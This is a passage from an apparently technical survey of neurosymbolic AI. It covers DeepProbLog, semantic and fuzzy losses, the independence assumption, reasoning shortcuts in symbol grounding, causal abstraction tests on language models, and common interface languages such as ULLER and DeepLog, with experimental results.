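Suppose the individual images are unlabelled, but we know that the digits in the table's two images add up to 3. Only the first row has that sum, so the first image must be a 1 and the second a 2. Training compares these updated probabilities with the original ones. The probability that the first image is a 1 has risen from 0.8 to 1, so the network's score for "1" should rise in proportion to the difference, 0.2, and its score for "7" should fall by the same amount. For the second image, the difference is 0.4.

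An untrained network gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. If two images are labelled with a sum of 3, the digits could then be 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 or 3 + 0, with equal probability. For the first image, the label raises the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from about 0.1 to 0.25 each and rules out the other digits. Other sums are more informative. If the sum is 0, both images must be zeros. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn to recognise 1 from pairs with a sum of 1, and so on up to 9.

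In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary network that predicted the sum directly from the images. The table gives the percentage of correct sums on test images:

| Numbers to add | Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One digit each | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
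| One digit each | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two digits each | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two digits each | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two digits each | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

The ordinary network had to learn to add digits as well as read them, so the gap mostly measures how much the addition rule helped. The 67.2% is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 25 points. A digit-reading network trained only on one-digit sums also got 93.4% of two-digit sums right with no further training, because only the rule for combining digits had changed.

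The probabilistic part of the program can also make training more tolerant of wrong labels. One experiment replaced 80% of the sums with random numbers from 0 to 18. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 8.8% and DeepProbLog's to 46.4%. DeepProbLog's accuracy rose to 73.2% when the program included a probabilistic fact meaning "this label is noise" and learned its probability. The program estimated that 80.3% of the labels were noisy.

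DeepProbLog gets its derivatives from the circuit for each query, but joint training doesn't require differentiating the reasoning. Marra and colleagues point out that any reasoning program will work if it can compute the updated probabilities of the symbols given the label. The network can learn from those probabilities alone.

### Rules in the training objective

Some systems use logic only during training. The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a penalty equal to −ln P, where P is the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a rule. One such rule is that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. If a network gives red a probability of 0.9 and green 0.8, and we treat these as independent, the rule holds with probability 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If the probability of green falls to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.09. The penalty doesn't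 depend on the true colour, so a developer with a few labelled photographs can also train on thousands of unlabelled ones.

When DeepProbLog trains on sums, it minimizes the same quantity as a semantic loss, but it still uses its rules to answer queries after training. A network trained with a semantic loss runs without the rules, so it is as fast as any other network, but it can still report red and green together in an unfamiliar photograph. Adding a rule also requires more training. Marra and colleagues add that explicit rules let a user see which symbols led to an answer and correct a wrong one, though the rules don't explain how the network arrived at its symbols.

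Putting rules in the loss has a serious drawback for an interface layer, because an application can't query or change a rule that was used only to train the network.

### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic combines a network's outputs with less computation. It treats a number between 0 and 1 as a degree of truth instead of the probability that something is true. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives the example that someone is happy only if they have a coffee or a publication. Suppose happiness has the value 1, and coffee and publication each have 0.5. In Łukasiewicz logic, a common kind of fuzzy logic, "or" adds the two values, capped at 1, so the statement is completely true. If the numbers are instead independent probabilities, the chance of having neither a coffee nor a publication is 0.25, so the statement is true with probability 0.75.

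The fuzzy calculation evaluates the formula once and avoids summing over possible worlds, the step that takes the most computation in probabilistic inference. Logic Tensor Networks use this calculation to train networks, adjusting them to make a set of first-order formulas as true as possible. Probabilistic soft logic attaches weights to rules, like Markov logic, but its atoms can take any value from 0 to 1. This makes finding the most probable world a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve quickly even with many atoms.

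One objection to fuzzy systems is that they don't accumulate weak evidence. Suppose a broken window, a barking dog and an open gate each have a truth value of 0.3, and each clue has its own soft-logic rule of the form "if clue, then burglary". Such a rule is fully satisfied once the burglary is at least as true as the clue, so a burglary value of 0.3 satisfies all three rules and would satisfy a hundred like them. In ProbLog, if each clue independently establishes a burglary with probability 0.3, three clues give 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 and ten give 0.97.

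However, the objection depends on how the user writes the rules. We can merge the three into "if there is a broken window or a barking dog or an open gate, there is a burglary". Łukasiewicz "or" adds the values, so the rule now requires 0.9, and a fourth clue would make the burglary completely true. In classical logic, the merged rule is equivalent to the three separate ones. Fuzzy values suit matters of degree, such as how busy a street is, but a user who wants to weigh evidence has to watch for differences in wording that wouldn't matter in classical logic.

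De Smet and De Raedt show that fuzzy and probabilistic systems have a common form. A system multiplies a logical value by a degree of belief for each assignment of values to the symbols, then adds up the products. They fit 26 systems into this scheme. But they also complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems, each with its own language. Neurosymbolic researchers therefore have a common language mostly in theory, roughly as Domingos found for users of graphical models in 2006.

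### Two lights and one impossible case

Many of these systems assume that symbols are independent given the input, so the probability of any combination is the product of the symbols' separate probabilities. This causes trouble when the network should be uncertain. Suppose glare hides whether a traffic light is red or green, although one of the two is clearly on. The right answer is a probability of 0.5 for "red only" and 0.5 for "green only". A network with independent outputs can give red and green 0.5 each, but this puts 0.25 on each of the four combinations, including the impossible one where both are on.

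The semantic loss penalizes that 0.25. The penalty reaches zero only when the probability of red or green is exactly 0, so training pushes the network towards certainty that a particular light is off, even though it has no evidence about which one.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* that, for every rule, an independent network satisfies the rule with certainty exactly when the outputs it has fixed at 0 or 1 guarantee the rule by themselves. For example, "red is off" guarantees the traffic-light rule whether or not green is on. The network must therefore be certain about more symbols when a rule takes more of them to guarantee.

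They also describe how the loss depends on the outputs. It is convex, which rules out separate low points, only if the rule just fixes some symbols and leaves the others free. For most other rules, the set of best solutions is not convex and may be in disconnected pieces. For a sum of 3, the four possible pairs of digits are isolated solutions. Halfway between "0 and 3" and "1 and 2", a network that treats the two digits as independent would give each candidate digit a probability of 0.5, and the probability of the correct sum would fall from 1 to 0.5.

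These theorems concern one input at a time and a loss that only rewards satisfying the rule. They describe the space of output probabilities, not the network's weights. Digit addition trains well despite its isolated solutions because the same network processes thousands of pairs, and most pairs rule out its mistakes on the others.

### Do labels remove the problem?

Faronius and Dos Martires argue that the bias comes from leaving out negative examples, which the original semantic loss includes, and not from assuming independence. They represented a traffic light with pairs of handwritten digits, using a 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off. The label indicated only whether a pair obeyed the rule. Two independent networks, one per light, learned to identify all four combinations almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the examples that broke the rule, the networks classified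 every light as off, even in pairs where both were on.

They also tested a single network with one output for each of the four combinations, which doesn't assume independence, but it did worse. It learned to recognise pairs with both lights on, but for all other pairs it gave most of the probability to the same permitted combination, because training kept reinforcing whichever of the three had started out slightly more probable.

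Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that this test is too easy. Every pair that breaks the rule consists of two 1s, so the networks can learn what a 1 looks like from the negative label, and anything else must be a 0. They changed the label to indicate whether the two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and vice versa now gets every label right. All 20 of their independent networks learned to predict the label, but 11 had the digits swapped, with high confidence.

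Because the labels don't determine which reading is correct, a network shown two different digits does best by assigning probability 0.5 each to "0 and 1" and "1 and 0". If its outputs were independent and each equal to 0.5, all four combinations would again have probability 0.25, and the network could no longer predict the label.

The general theorem assumes that each input fully determines its true symbols and that the symbols determine the label. The labels may leave several readings of an input possible. An independent network can give some probability to each of these readings only if they agree on certain symbols and include every combination of the others. It can give them any probabilities the user might want only if there are at most two readings and they differ in a single symbol. This would happen if the label were the first digit, so that the second digit didn't matter. Van Krieken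 and colleagues consider such cases useless in practice.

Independent networks do worse when the input doesn't determine the symbols, as with the glare on the traffic light, because the correct probabilities may involve dependence between symbols. Faronius and Dos Martires's result is good evidence that informative labels can prevent the bias, but their experiment doesn't test this case, since its digits are legible.

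Dropping the independence assumption isn't enough to solve the problem either. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network that predicts the second digit after choosing the first, separately with two objectives. With the semantic loss, it identified 99.9% of symbols in the traffic-light task but was as overconfident as the independent network when the label was whether the digits differ. With an objective that spreads probability evenly over all combinations consistent with the label, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 55 to 10 points in the second task, but its accuracy in the traffic-light task dropped to 88.8%.

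### Writing the dependence into the model

Marra and colleagues call it a misconception that symbols in neurosymbolic systems must be independent, and write that independence is a modelling choice. John's and Mary's calls depend on each other in ProbLog although all the random facts are independent, and the same technique works for the traffic light. The network can predict whether a light is on and, separately, which colour it would be, instead of predicting red and green directly. Two rules then define red as "on, and the colour is red" and green as "on, and the colour is green". If the light is on with probability 1 and the colour is red with probability 0.5, the program gives "red only" and "green only" a probability of 0.5 each, and red and green cannot both be true whatever the network outputs.

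We can handle swapped digits similarly by adding one random fact, "the readings are swapped", which is true with probability 0.5 and applies to both images. The label is the same whether or not the fact is true, so changing this probability would not affect the training loss.

Van Krieken and colleagues accept that adding facts to a program in a language such as DeepProbLog can create any dependence. Their theorems apply to a fixed program and set of symbols, and they note that people testing systems on standard benchmarks generally don't change the program. The user also has to foresee which symbols the network might confuse, which is easy for two lights but hard for a camera that reports 20 properties of a street.

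A Markov network can represent the dependence directly. Suppose the neural network's outputs are again 0.5 for red and 0.5 for green, and a strict factor gives the impossible combination a score of zero. The other three combinations score 0.25 each, and dividing by their total of 0.75 gives each a probability of one third. The rule now holds with certainty whatever the outputs are, so there is no probability of a violation for training to reduce. But the model again needs a partition function, here 0.75, which the program must compute for every input.

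Several systems allow dependence between symbols, either accepting the drawbacks or working around them. Neural Markov logic networks replace the weighted formulas of Markov logic with a neural network that scores small groups of objects and the relations between them. NeuPSL feeds a network's outputs into probabilistic soft logic, whose rules can link any of the symbols. The learned Sudoku model represents dependence with tables of penalties for pairs of cells. Van Krieken and colleagues report that NeuPSL and other methods that allow dependence have been significantly more accurate than methods that assume independence.

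Another option is to average several independent networks. If one assigns all its probability to "red only" and another to "green only", their average is the correct answer. BEARS, a method designed to expose ambiguous symbols, trains a varied group of networks and averages them. Two networks are enough for the traffic light, but the number needed to cover every permitted combination can grow exponentially with the number of symbols.

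### Filling in symbols step by step

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) keeps the independence assumption but applies it only within one step at a time. The model starts with every symbol hidden. At each step, the network predicts all the hidden symbols independently, the program reveals some of them, and the network predicts the rest again given what has been revealed. For the traffic light, it might first draw red as on or off, with probability 0.5 each. The network then predicts that green is off if red is on, and on if red is off. The predictions within each step are independent, but the finished combinations are "red only" and "green only", with probability 0.5 each.

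The extra flexibility didn't reduce accuracy on digit addition, where nothing is ambiguous. With 15 digits per number, the diffusion model got 77.3% of sums right, against 76.8% for A-NeSI, which trains networks to do the inference. In a harder test, finding routes on a map, the network takes a picture of a 30 × 30 grid and assigns one of five travel costs to each cell, so there are 5⁹⁰⁰ possible cost maps. A standard search algorithm then finds the route. The network learns only from examples of lowest-cost routes. The diffusion model found a lowest-cost route 97.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier method that used discrete costs and 93.7% for one that used continuous costs.

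The researchers also used tasks in which the labels can't fully determine the symbols. One is a version of digit addition with a restricted set of sums. In another, the system looks at a dashboard photograph, extracts symbols such as a red light, and applies rules to decide what the car may do. Higher is better in this table, except for calibration error:

| Task | Measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion model |
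|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted addition | Symbols correct | 42.8% | 43.3% | 71.2% |
| Restricted addition | Calibration error | 69.4 | 36.8 | 4.6 |
| Driving | Score for actions | 63.7 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| Driving | Score for symbols | 10.4 | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Driving | Calibration error | 38.9 | 16.0 | 18.9 |

The diffusion model did far better than the other methods on restricted addition. On real driving photographs, DeepProbLog chose actions slightly better than the diffusion model but got the symbols badly wrong, and BEARS was a little better than the diffusion model on both symbols and calibration. The addition results come from a version of the diffusion model that needs a circuit for the rules, while the driving results come from a version that doesn't.

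The diffusion model gives only approximate answers. To make a prediction, it generates many complete sets of symbols, runs the rules on each and takes the most common result. Training without a circuit also uses sampling, and it relies on labels that divide into parts, such as the cells of a route, so that a guess can be partly right. If the label is a single yes or no and few guesses produce the right one, most samples provide no training signal.

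## Whether the symbols mean what their names say

A programmer who links a network to the predicate Pedestrian(photo) chooses the predicate's name, but training determines which photos make it true. Most neurosymbolic systems are trained only on whether the final answer is correct. They can therefore learn a reasoning shortcut, in which the system follows its rules and gets the right answers even though its symbols don't mean what their names suggest.

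### Pedestrians, red lights and zeros

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network learns from dashboard photographs that people have labelled only "stop" or "go". Suppose the network reports a red light whenever it sees either a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. Every label still comes out right. The trouble starts when someone reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way:

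| Scene | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency | Correct for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | go | stop |

The ambulance's rules are correct and its software applies them correctly, yet it drives at pedestrians. Testing the car's actions could not have revealed the problem. An engineer might prove that the ambulance always stops when Pedestrian is true, but the proof, though valid, would be useless because the network never sets Pedestrian to true.

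Marra and colleagues give a more extreme case. A network reads three images of digits and is trained only on the constraint that the first two add up to the third, a + b = c, without being given the sums. A network that labels every image 0 always satisfies this constraint, because 0 + 0 = 0.

We can check for other wrong solutions by writing f(n) for the digit the network outputs when given an image of n. The example 0 + 0 = 0 requires f(0) + f(0) = f(0), so f(0) is 0. Then 1 + 1 = 2 gives f(2) = 2f(1), 1 + 2 = 3 gives f(3) = 3f(1), and so on up to f(9) = 9f(1). Since f(9) must be a single digit, f(1) is either 0 or 1. If the training data covers all these sums, the network can therefore satisfy the constraint only by labelling every digit correctly or by labelling every digit 0. The second solution is much easier to learn, because the output doesn't depend on the image.

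### Why more data may not help

Statisticians call something unidentifiable if different versions of it predict exactly the same data. The meaning of Pedestrian is unidentifiable for the car, because a network that reads every scene correctly and one that treats pedestrians and red lights as the same thing give the same "stop" or "go" for every photograph. No number of additional "stop" or "go" labels would favour either network.

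Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts when each photograph determines the symbols and the symbols determine the label. The car can meet four kinds of scene. Three require "stop", and for each of them the network can output any of the three combinations of symbols that lead to "stop". The fourth requires "go", which only one combination leads to. The network can therefore assign symbols to the scenes in 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 = 27 ways, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, a label that fits M combinations multiplies the total by Mᴹ. If a stop sign becomes a third reason to stop, seven combinations lead to "stop" and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1, or 823,542.

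The number of shortcuts depends on both the rules and the data. If each of the four scenes required a different action, the car would have no shortcuts. If no photograph shows a pedestrian at a red light, the network can report anything for that scene, even a clear road, and the number of shortcuts rises from 26 to 35.

In digit addition, a few more examples can rule out every wrong reading of the digits. Suppose the only training sums are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four digits fit both sums. One of the 59 wrong readings takes 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the 5 and the other three digits follow from it.

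The network's design also affects how many shortcuts are possible. When the label is whether two binary digits differ, a network that processes both images together can learn any of 15 shortcuts, but if it processes each image separately, the only possible shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

If the count is zero, a probabilistic system such as DeepProbLog that predicts the labels perfectly must also have the right symbols. The guarantee weakens when the network makes some mistakes, as real networks do. For tasks such as addition, Marconato and colleagues cite a bound in which the error rate on individual digits is at most a constant times the k-th root of the error rate on sums of k digits. For two digits, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 on the sums is compatible with about 1 in 100 on the digits, up to that constant.

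Shortcuts also occur in practice. Van Krieken and colleagues trained 20 networks on this task, and 11 swapped 0 and 1, about the number expected by chance. Marconato and colleagues report that neurosymbolic systems can also choose actions accurately on real driving photographs while confusing pedestrians with red lights.

### What the remedies cost

Developers can pay for better symbols in several ways:

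| Remedy | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the symbols | Annotation, in the worst case of every combination of symbols | Correct symbols for the annotated combinations, if the network fits the labels |
| Several tasks that share symbols | Labels for each task | No shortcuts, if only the correct reading satisfies all the tasks |
| Calibrated uncertainty | Several networks or a more complex one | None about meaning |
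| Symbols from pretrained models | Little annotation | None |

A camera that reports 20 yes-or-no properties of a street can produce more than a million combinations, so nobody will annotate them all. Another method needs only a few labelled examples of each symbol and assigns a new image to the symbol whose examples it most resembles. This works as well as full annotation if the images of different symbols form separate clusters inside the network. According to Marconato and colleagues, both methods removed all the shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but neither did on real driving photographs. For the three digit images, a single labelled 1 would be enough, since f(1) = 1 fixes every other digit.

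Choosing tasks that leave no shortcuts is hard. Suppose the network that learns from the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 must also say whether the first digit is larger. This rules out the wrong reading described above, but reading 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gives the right sums and comparisons. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product instead of the comparison and write that only the correct reading then remains. However, swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gives the right sums and products, because neither depends on the order of the digits. A network that must give the sum, the product and the comparison has to read the digits correctly.

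An extra rule can sometimes replace the extra labels. For example, given the rule that red and green lights are never on together, a network that reads green lights correctly can't report a pedestrian at a green light as a red light. This works only if somebody thinks of the rule and the data contains photographs of pedestrians at green lights.

Calibrated uncertainty does not remove the shortcuts, but it makes them visible. A well-calibrated version of the car's network would give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each when shown a pedestrian. The car would still be certain to stop. In the ambulance, the same output means an even chance that a person is in the road, which is reason to brake. Developers can also use the uncertainty to decide which symbols to label first. Marconato and colleagues report that uncertainty estimates from BEARS work better for this than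 those from an ordinary neurosymbolic system, which often assigns high confidence to incorrect symbols.

Concept bottleneck models build labelled symbols into the network. The network first predicts properties that people have named, such as "red light", and then predicts the answer from those properties alone. The original version needs labels for every property, while label-free versions use pretrained language and vision-language models to propose the names and connect them to the network's vectors. Such models were trained on huge numbers of captioned images, so they are likely to separate pedestrians from traffic lights. But Marra and colleagues warn that the new system can inherit the pretrained models' mistakes, and Marconato and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which such models missed even basic visual concepts.

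Most concept bottleneck models also learn the step from concepts to answer, which allows further shortcuts. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd (1) or even (0). A model could report 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one, then learn to subtract the second value from the first. This rule gives the right answer on every training example if none has an even digit followed by an odd one, but it gives −1 for such a pair. Correct concept labels would not be enough to prevent such errors, since the model might still learn the wrong rule.

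### Reading a causal model out of a trained network

Researchers can also train a network without named symbols and then look inside it for variables that behave like those of a graphical model. Causal abstraction is a test for such variables. The researcher proposes a causal model and checks whether changes inside the neural network have the effects that the causal model predicts. In the simplest case, the causal model is a Bayesian network whose conditional probabilities are all 0 or 1.

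*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four binary inputs, x₁ to x₄. In the causal model, B₁ is true if the first two inputs match, B₂ is true if the last two match, and the output is true if B₁ and B₂ have the same value. The neural network's first layer calculates x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, and replaces negative results with 0. The first two results are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so they are a natural candidate for B₁.

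We can test this with the input (1, 1, 0, 1), for which B₁ is true and B₂ is false, so the output is false. For a second input, (1, 0, 0, 0), B₁ is false. If we copy this value of B₁ into the first case, B₁ and B₂ are both false, and the causal model predicts that the output will change to true. In the neural network, the first layer's values are (0, 0, 0, 1) for the first input and (1, 0, 0, 0) for the second. Replacing the first two values in the first case with those from the second gives (1, 0, 0, 1), and the later layers then output true, as predicted. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if every such swap has the predicted effect.

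In a large network, information about B₁ may be spread over hundreds of positions. Researchers therefore train a map, usually a rotation, that converts the vector into new coordinates, and swap some of these coordinates instead. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a strict definition in which each concept has its own block of coordinates, and changing the block must have the same effect as changing the concept.

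*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to grammar in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model. The model should continue "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". The researchers looked for a single coordinate that encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and swapped its value between sentences. In the layer where this worked best, the swap scored 4.3 on a measure of how much more probable the new verb form becomes relative to the original one. The model's vectors also fell on the side of the boundary that matched the verb form of their own sentence, as they should if the model uses this coordinate to choose the verb.

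### When the map does the work

A trained map might create the structure it is supposed to reveal. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input and that some vector in each layer leads to each possible output. Regardless of how the network solves the task, a flexible enough map can then calculate the value of any proposed variable from the information about the input, and turn a swapped value into a vector that produces the required output.

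They also tried this with language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a flexible map, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

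One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, so the match did seem to reflect something about the model. But there is good evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss these.

Linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues (2026) test an absurd rule, that a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". One direction in the model's vectors separates "man" from "woman", and an unrelated direction controls the verb. A linear map can combine the two. Swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman then also pushes the verb towards "are", so the swaps support the rule even though the model doesn't follow it.

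A more plausible rule can fail in the same way. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does this too, copying the absence of a carry from 18 + 11 into its computation of 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B where copying has this effect. When they removed the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on those dimensions to carry, though it isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

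Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. Some philosophers raised a similar problem long ago, arguing that with a loose enough mapping almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction but agree that it matters which mappings we allow, and they think generalization and prediction offer the best way to approach the question. The 2025 experiments give this some support. A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with another set. Their theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Swaps are therefore useful evidence when the map is simple, works on unfamiliar inputs and identifies a part that the network needs.

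### What rules can fix

The car's rule requires it to stop when either Pedestrian or RedLight is true. Swapping the two names doesn't change the rule, so reasoning with it cannot show which name belongs to which object. The ambulance's rule treats them differently. If the network also trains on correctly labelled emergencies and can recognise them, the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to three. In all three, the network reports pedestrians correctly and makes mistakes about red lights only when a pedestrian is present, when both vehicles have to stop anyway.

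Rules can occasionally determine what every symbol means without labels. For the three images of digits, the extra rule that not every image shows a 0 excludes the only shortcut, so a network that satisfies both rules must read all ten digits correctly. But this depends on whoever collected the images having chosen digits that really add up, which the rules can't establish.

A formal language therefore cannot determine which meanings its symbols have when several sets of meanings satisfy both the rules and the training labels. To narrow the choice further, someone has to connect the symbols to the world in another way, for example by labelling a photograph of a pedestrian.

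Explicit rules let developers look for the ambiguity before training. A program called countrss translates the question of how many shortcuts a task has into a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions. This is model counting again, and it is feasible only if the network processes separate objects separately. Where it works, developers can find out whether their labels leave the meaning of a symbol open, which they couldn't do for a network with no named symbols.

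## Other candidates: intermediate languages, tensor equations, text and code

Before a program such as countrss can count a task's shortcuts, someone has to write the task's rules in a notation it accepts. A developer who then wants to train with DeepProbLog and compare the result with Logic Tensor Networks has to write the same rules two more times. Domingos wanted an interface layer to remove this kind of duplicated work. Some researchers have responded with common languages for neurosymbolic systems. Domingos now proposes a single kind of equation for all of AI, while the developers of language models have mostly relied on text and code.

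### Attaching rules to any network

In *LYRICS*, Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) called their system "a generic interface layer for AI". They thought Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic already provided such a layer but had only a shallow connection to neural networks. A developer could train a network, freeze it and put the logic on top, but the rules could not then improve the network.

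In LYRICS, the user attaches each predicate to a piece of TensorFlow code, usually a neural network, and writes rules in first-order logic, such as "if a picture shows a bird, so does the rotated picture." The software uses fuzzy logic to turn each rule into a number between 0 and 1. For "every", it averages over all the objects, and for "at least one", it takes the largest value. Training adjusts the networks to maximize the weighted sum of these numbers.

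The team tried this on 3,312 scientific papers, which a network had to sort into six topics by the words they contained. Each topic had a rule that papers on that topic cite only papers on the same topic. The rules raised accuracy from 60.1% to 67.4% when 10% of the papers were labelled, and from 72.6% to 78.0% when 90% were labelled, just above the best earlier method's 77.6%. On a second task, grouping the words of a sentence into phrases, the rules added less than half a point, probably because the network had already learned most of the same patterns from its labelled sentences.

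LYRICS evaluates every rule on every combination of objects. A rule about one paper citing another is therefore evaluated on about 11 million pairs per topic, although the collection contains only 4,732 citations. The rule is automatically true for all other pairs, so even if it failed at every citation, its average truth value would be above 0.999. LYRICS doesn't learn rule weights, so the user has to compensate by choosing a large one.

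### One formula with several meanings

LYRICS also requires fuzzy logic. *ULLER* (van Krieken, Badreddine and colleagues, 2024) keeps the formula separate from the method that evaluates it. Its language is first-order logic with one addition, a statement such as n₁ := f(image₁), which means "run f on the first image and call the result n₁". The function f may be a neural network, a die roll or an ordinary calculation.

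Take the two handwritten digits from the DeepProbLog example, which the network most likely reads as a 1 (probability 0.8) and a 2 (probability 0.6). The ULLER formula "n₁ := f(image₁), n₂ := f(image₂) (n₁ + n₂ = 3)" then has a different value under each interpretation:

| Interpretation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | use the likeliest digits, 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| Probabilistic | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
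| Fuzzy (Gödel) | the smaller of 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fuzzy (Łukasiewicz) | 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 | 0.4 |

The new statement also removes an ambiguity. In ordinary notation, "dice() = 6 and even(dice())" could refer to one throw or two. In ULLER, the user names each throw, so the probability is 1/6 if both conditions apply to the same throw and 1/12 if they apply to different throws.

This would make it much easier to compare systems on the same task. But although ULLER gives different systems a common notation, their answers can still mean different things. The 0.6 is not the probability that the digits add up to 3, so an application's developer has to know which interpretation produced it. An interface layer is supposed to make that unnecessary.

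A further objection from Manhaeve and colleagues (2026), that ULLER had no public implementation, is out of date. *NeSyCat* (2026) reformulates ULLER using monads, a construct from functional programming that defines how to run an uncertain step and pass its result to the next one, and came with first implementations in Python and Haskell. Schellhorn, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2026) then added neural network training in *NeSyCat Torch*. Their Python rule for digit addition takes four lines, and the same lines work for training with unnormalized scores and for evaluation with probabilities. They report that it is faster and more accurate than DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks on single-digit addition.

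That test is easy for probabilistic methods because there are only 100 pairs of digits. Van Krieken and colleagues leave efficient inference to the underlying systems and warn that exact probabilistic evaluation will be intractable in most practical cases.

### Why DeepLog puts the layer lower

Derkinderen and colleagues think an attempt at a common high-level language for neurosymbolic AI is "likely to fail", because researchers in knowledge representation, the older field that studies how to write down what a program knows, haven't agreed on one either. Manhaeve and colleagues add that different communities want different syntax.

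The disagreement is about what rules mean as well as their syntax. Suppose a system with a camera and a seismic sensor has the rule that an alarm should sound if and only if there is a burglary or an earthquake. If the rule is a constraint, separate networks predict the alarm, the burglary and the earthquake, and their outputs may still violate the rule after training, as with a semantic loss. If the rule is a definition, only the burglary and the earthquake have networks, and the program computes the alarm from their outputs, so the alarm can't be inconsistent with them. A common language has to fix one reading or require users to specify which they mean.

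DeepLog, the framework that Derkinderen and colleagues designed, leaves the high-level languages alone and standardizes what lies beneath them. It divides a neurosymbolic system into three levels:

| Level | What it specifies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | the model, as its user writes it | DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks |
| Intermediate | what to calculate | propositional logic, PyTorch's standard layers, the DeepLog language |
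| Computational | how to calculate it | circuits, operations on arrays |

Compilers for ordinary programming languages often have a similar middle level, so each language needs one translator into it and each type of processor needs one translator out of it.

The intermediate language builds on the scheme of De Smet and De Raedt, which adds up products of logical values and degrees of belief. Suppose the camera's network gives a burglary a probability of 0.3 and the sensor's network gives an earthquake 0.2:

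| Burglary | Earthquake | Logic: is either true? | Belief | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| no | yes | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| no | no | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |

The probability that the alarm should sound is 0.44. If a developer replaces the calculation with Łukasiewicz logic, the answer becomes 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. In DeepLog, every atom and operation has a label that states whether it is Boolean, probabilistic or fuzzy. These labels deal with ULLER's problem of unexplained numbers. Each DeepLog module records what kind of value it takes and returns, and the software inserts conversions between modules and reports incompatible inputs.

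Because everything else can stay the same, Derkinderen and colleagues could compare methods more directly than researchers usually can. In one task, a system sees a 4 × 4 Sudoku grid of handwritten digits and has to judge whether it is valid, learning only from grids labelled valid or invalid. In the other, it adds two four-digit numbers. The Sudoku score is average precision, on which guessing gets about 50%:

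| Method | Sudoku | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic rules inside the model | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Fuzzy rules inside the model (Gödel) | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Probabilistic rules only in the training objective | 52.7% | – |
| Neural network without rules | 52.7% | – |

The choice between two kinds of fuzzy logic made a large difference on Sudoku, where Łukasiewicz operators scored only 50.0%. The researchers ran these experiments to demonstrate the software, not to find the best method, and they didn't adjust the rules' weight in the training objective. But they could switch methods by changing a few lines of code, as an interface layer should allow.

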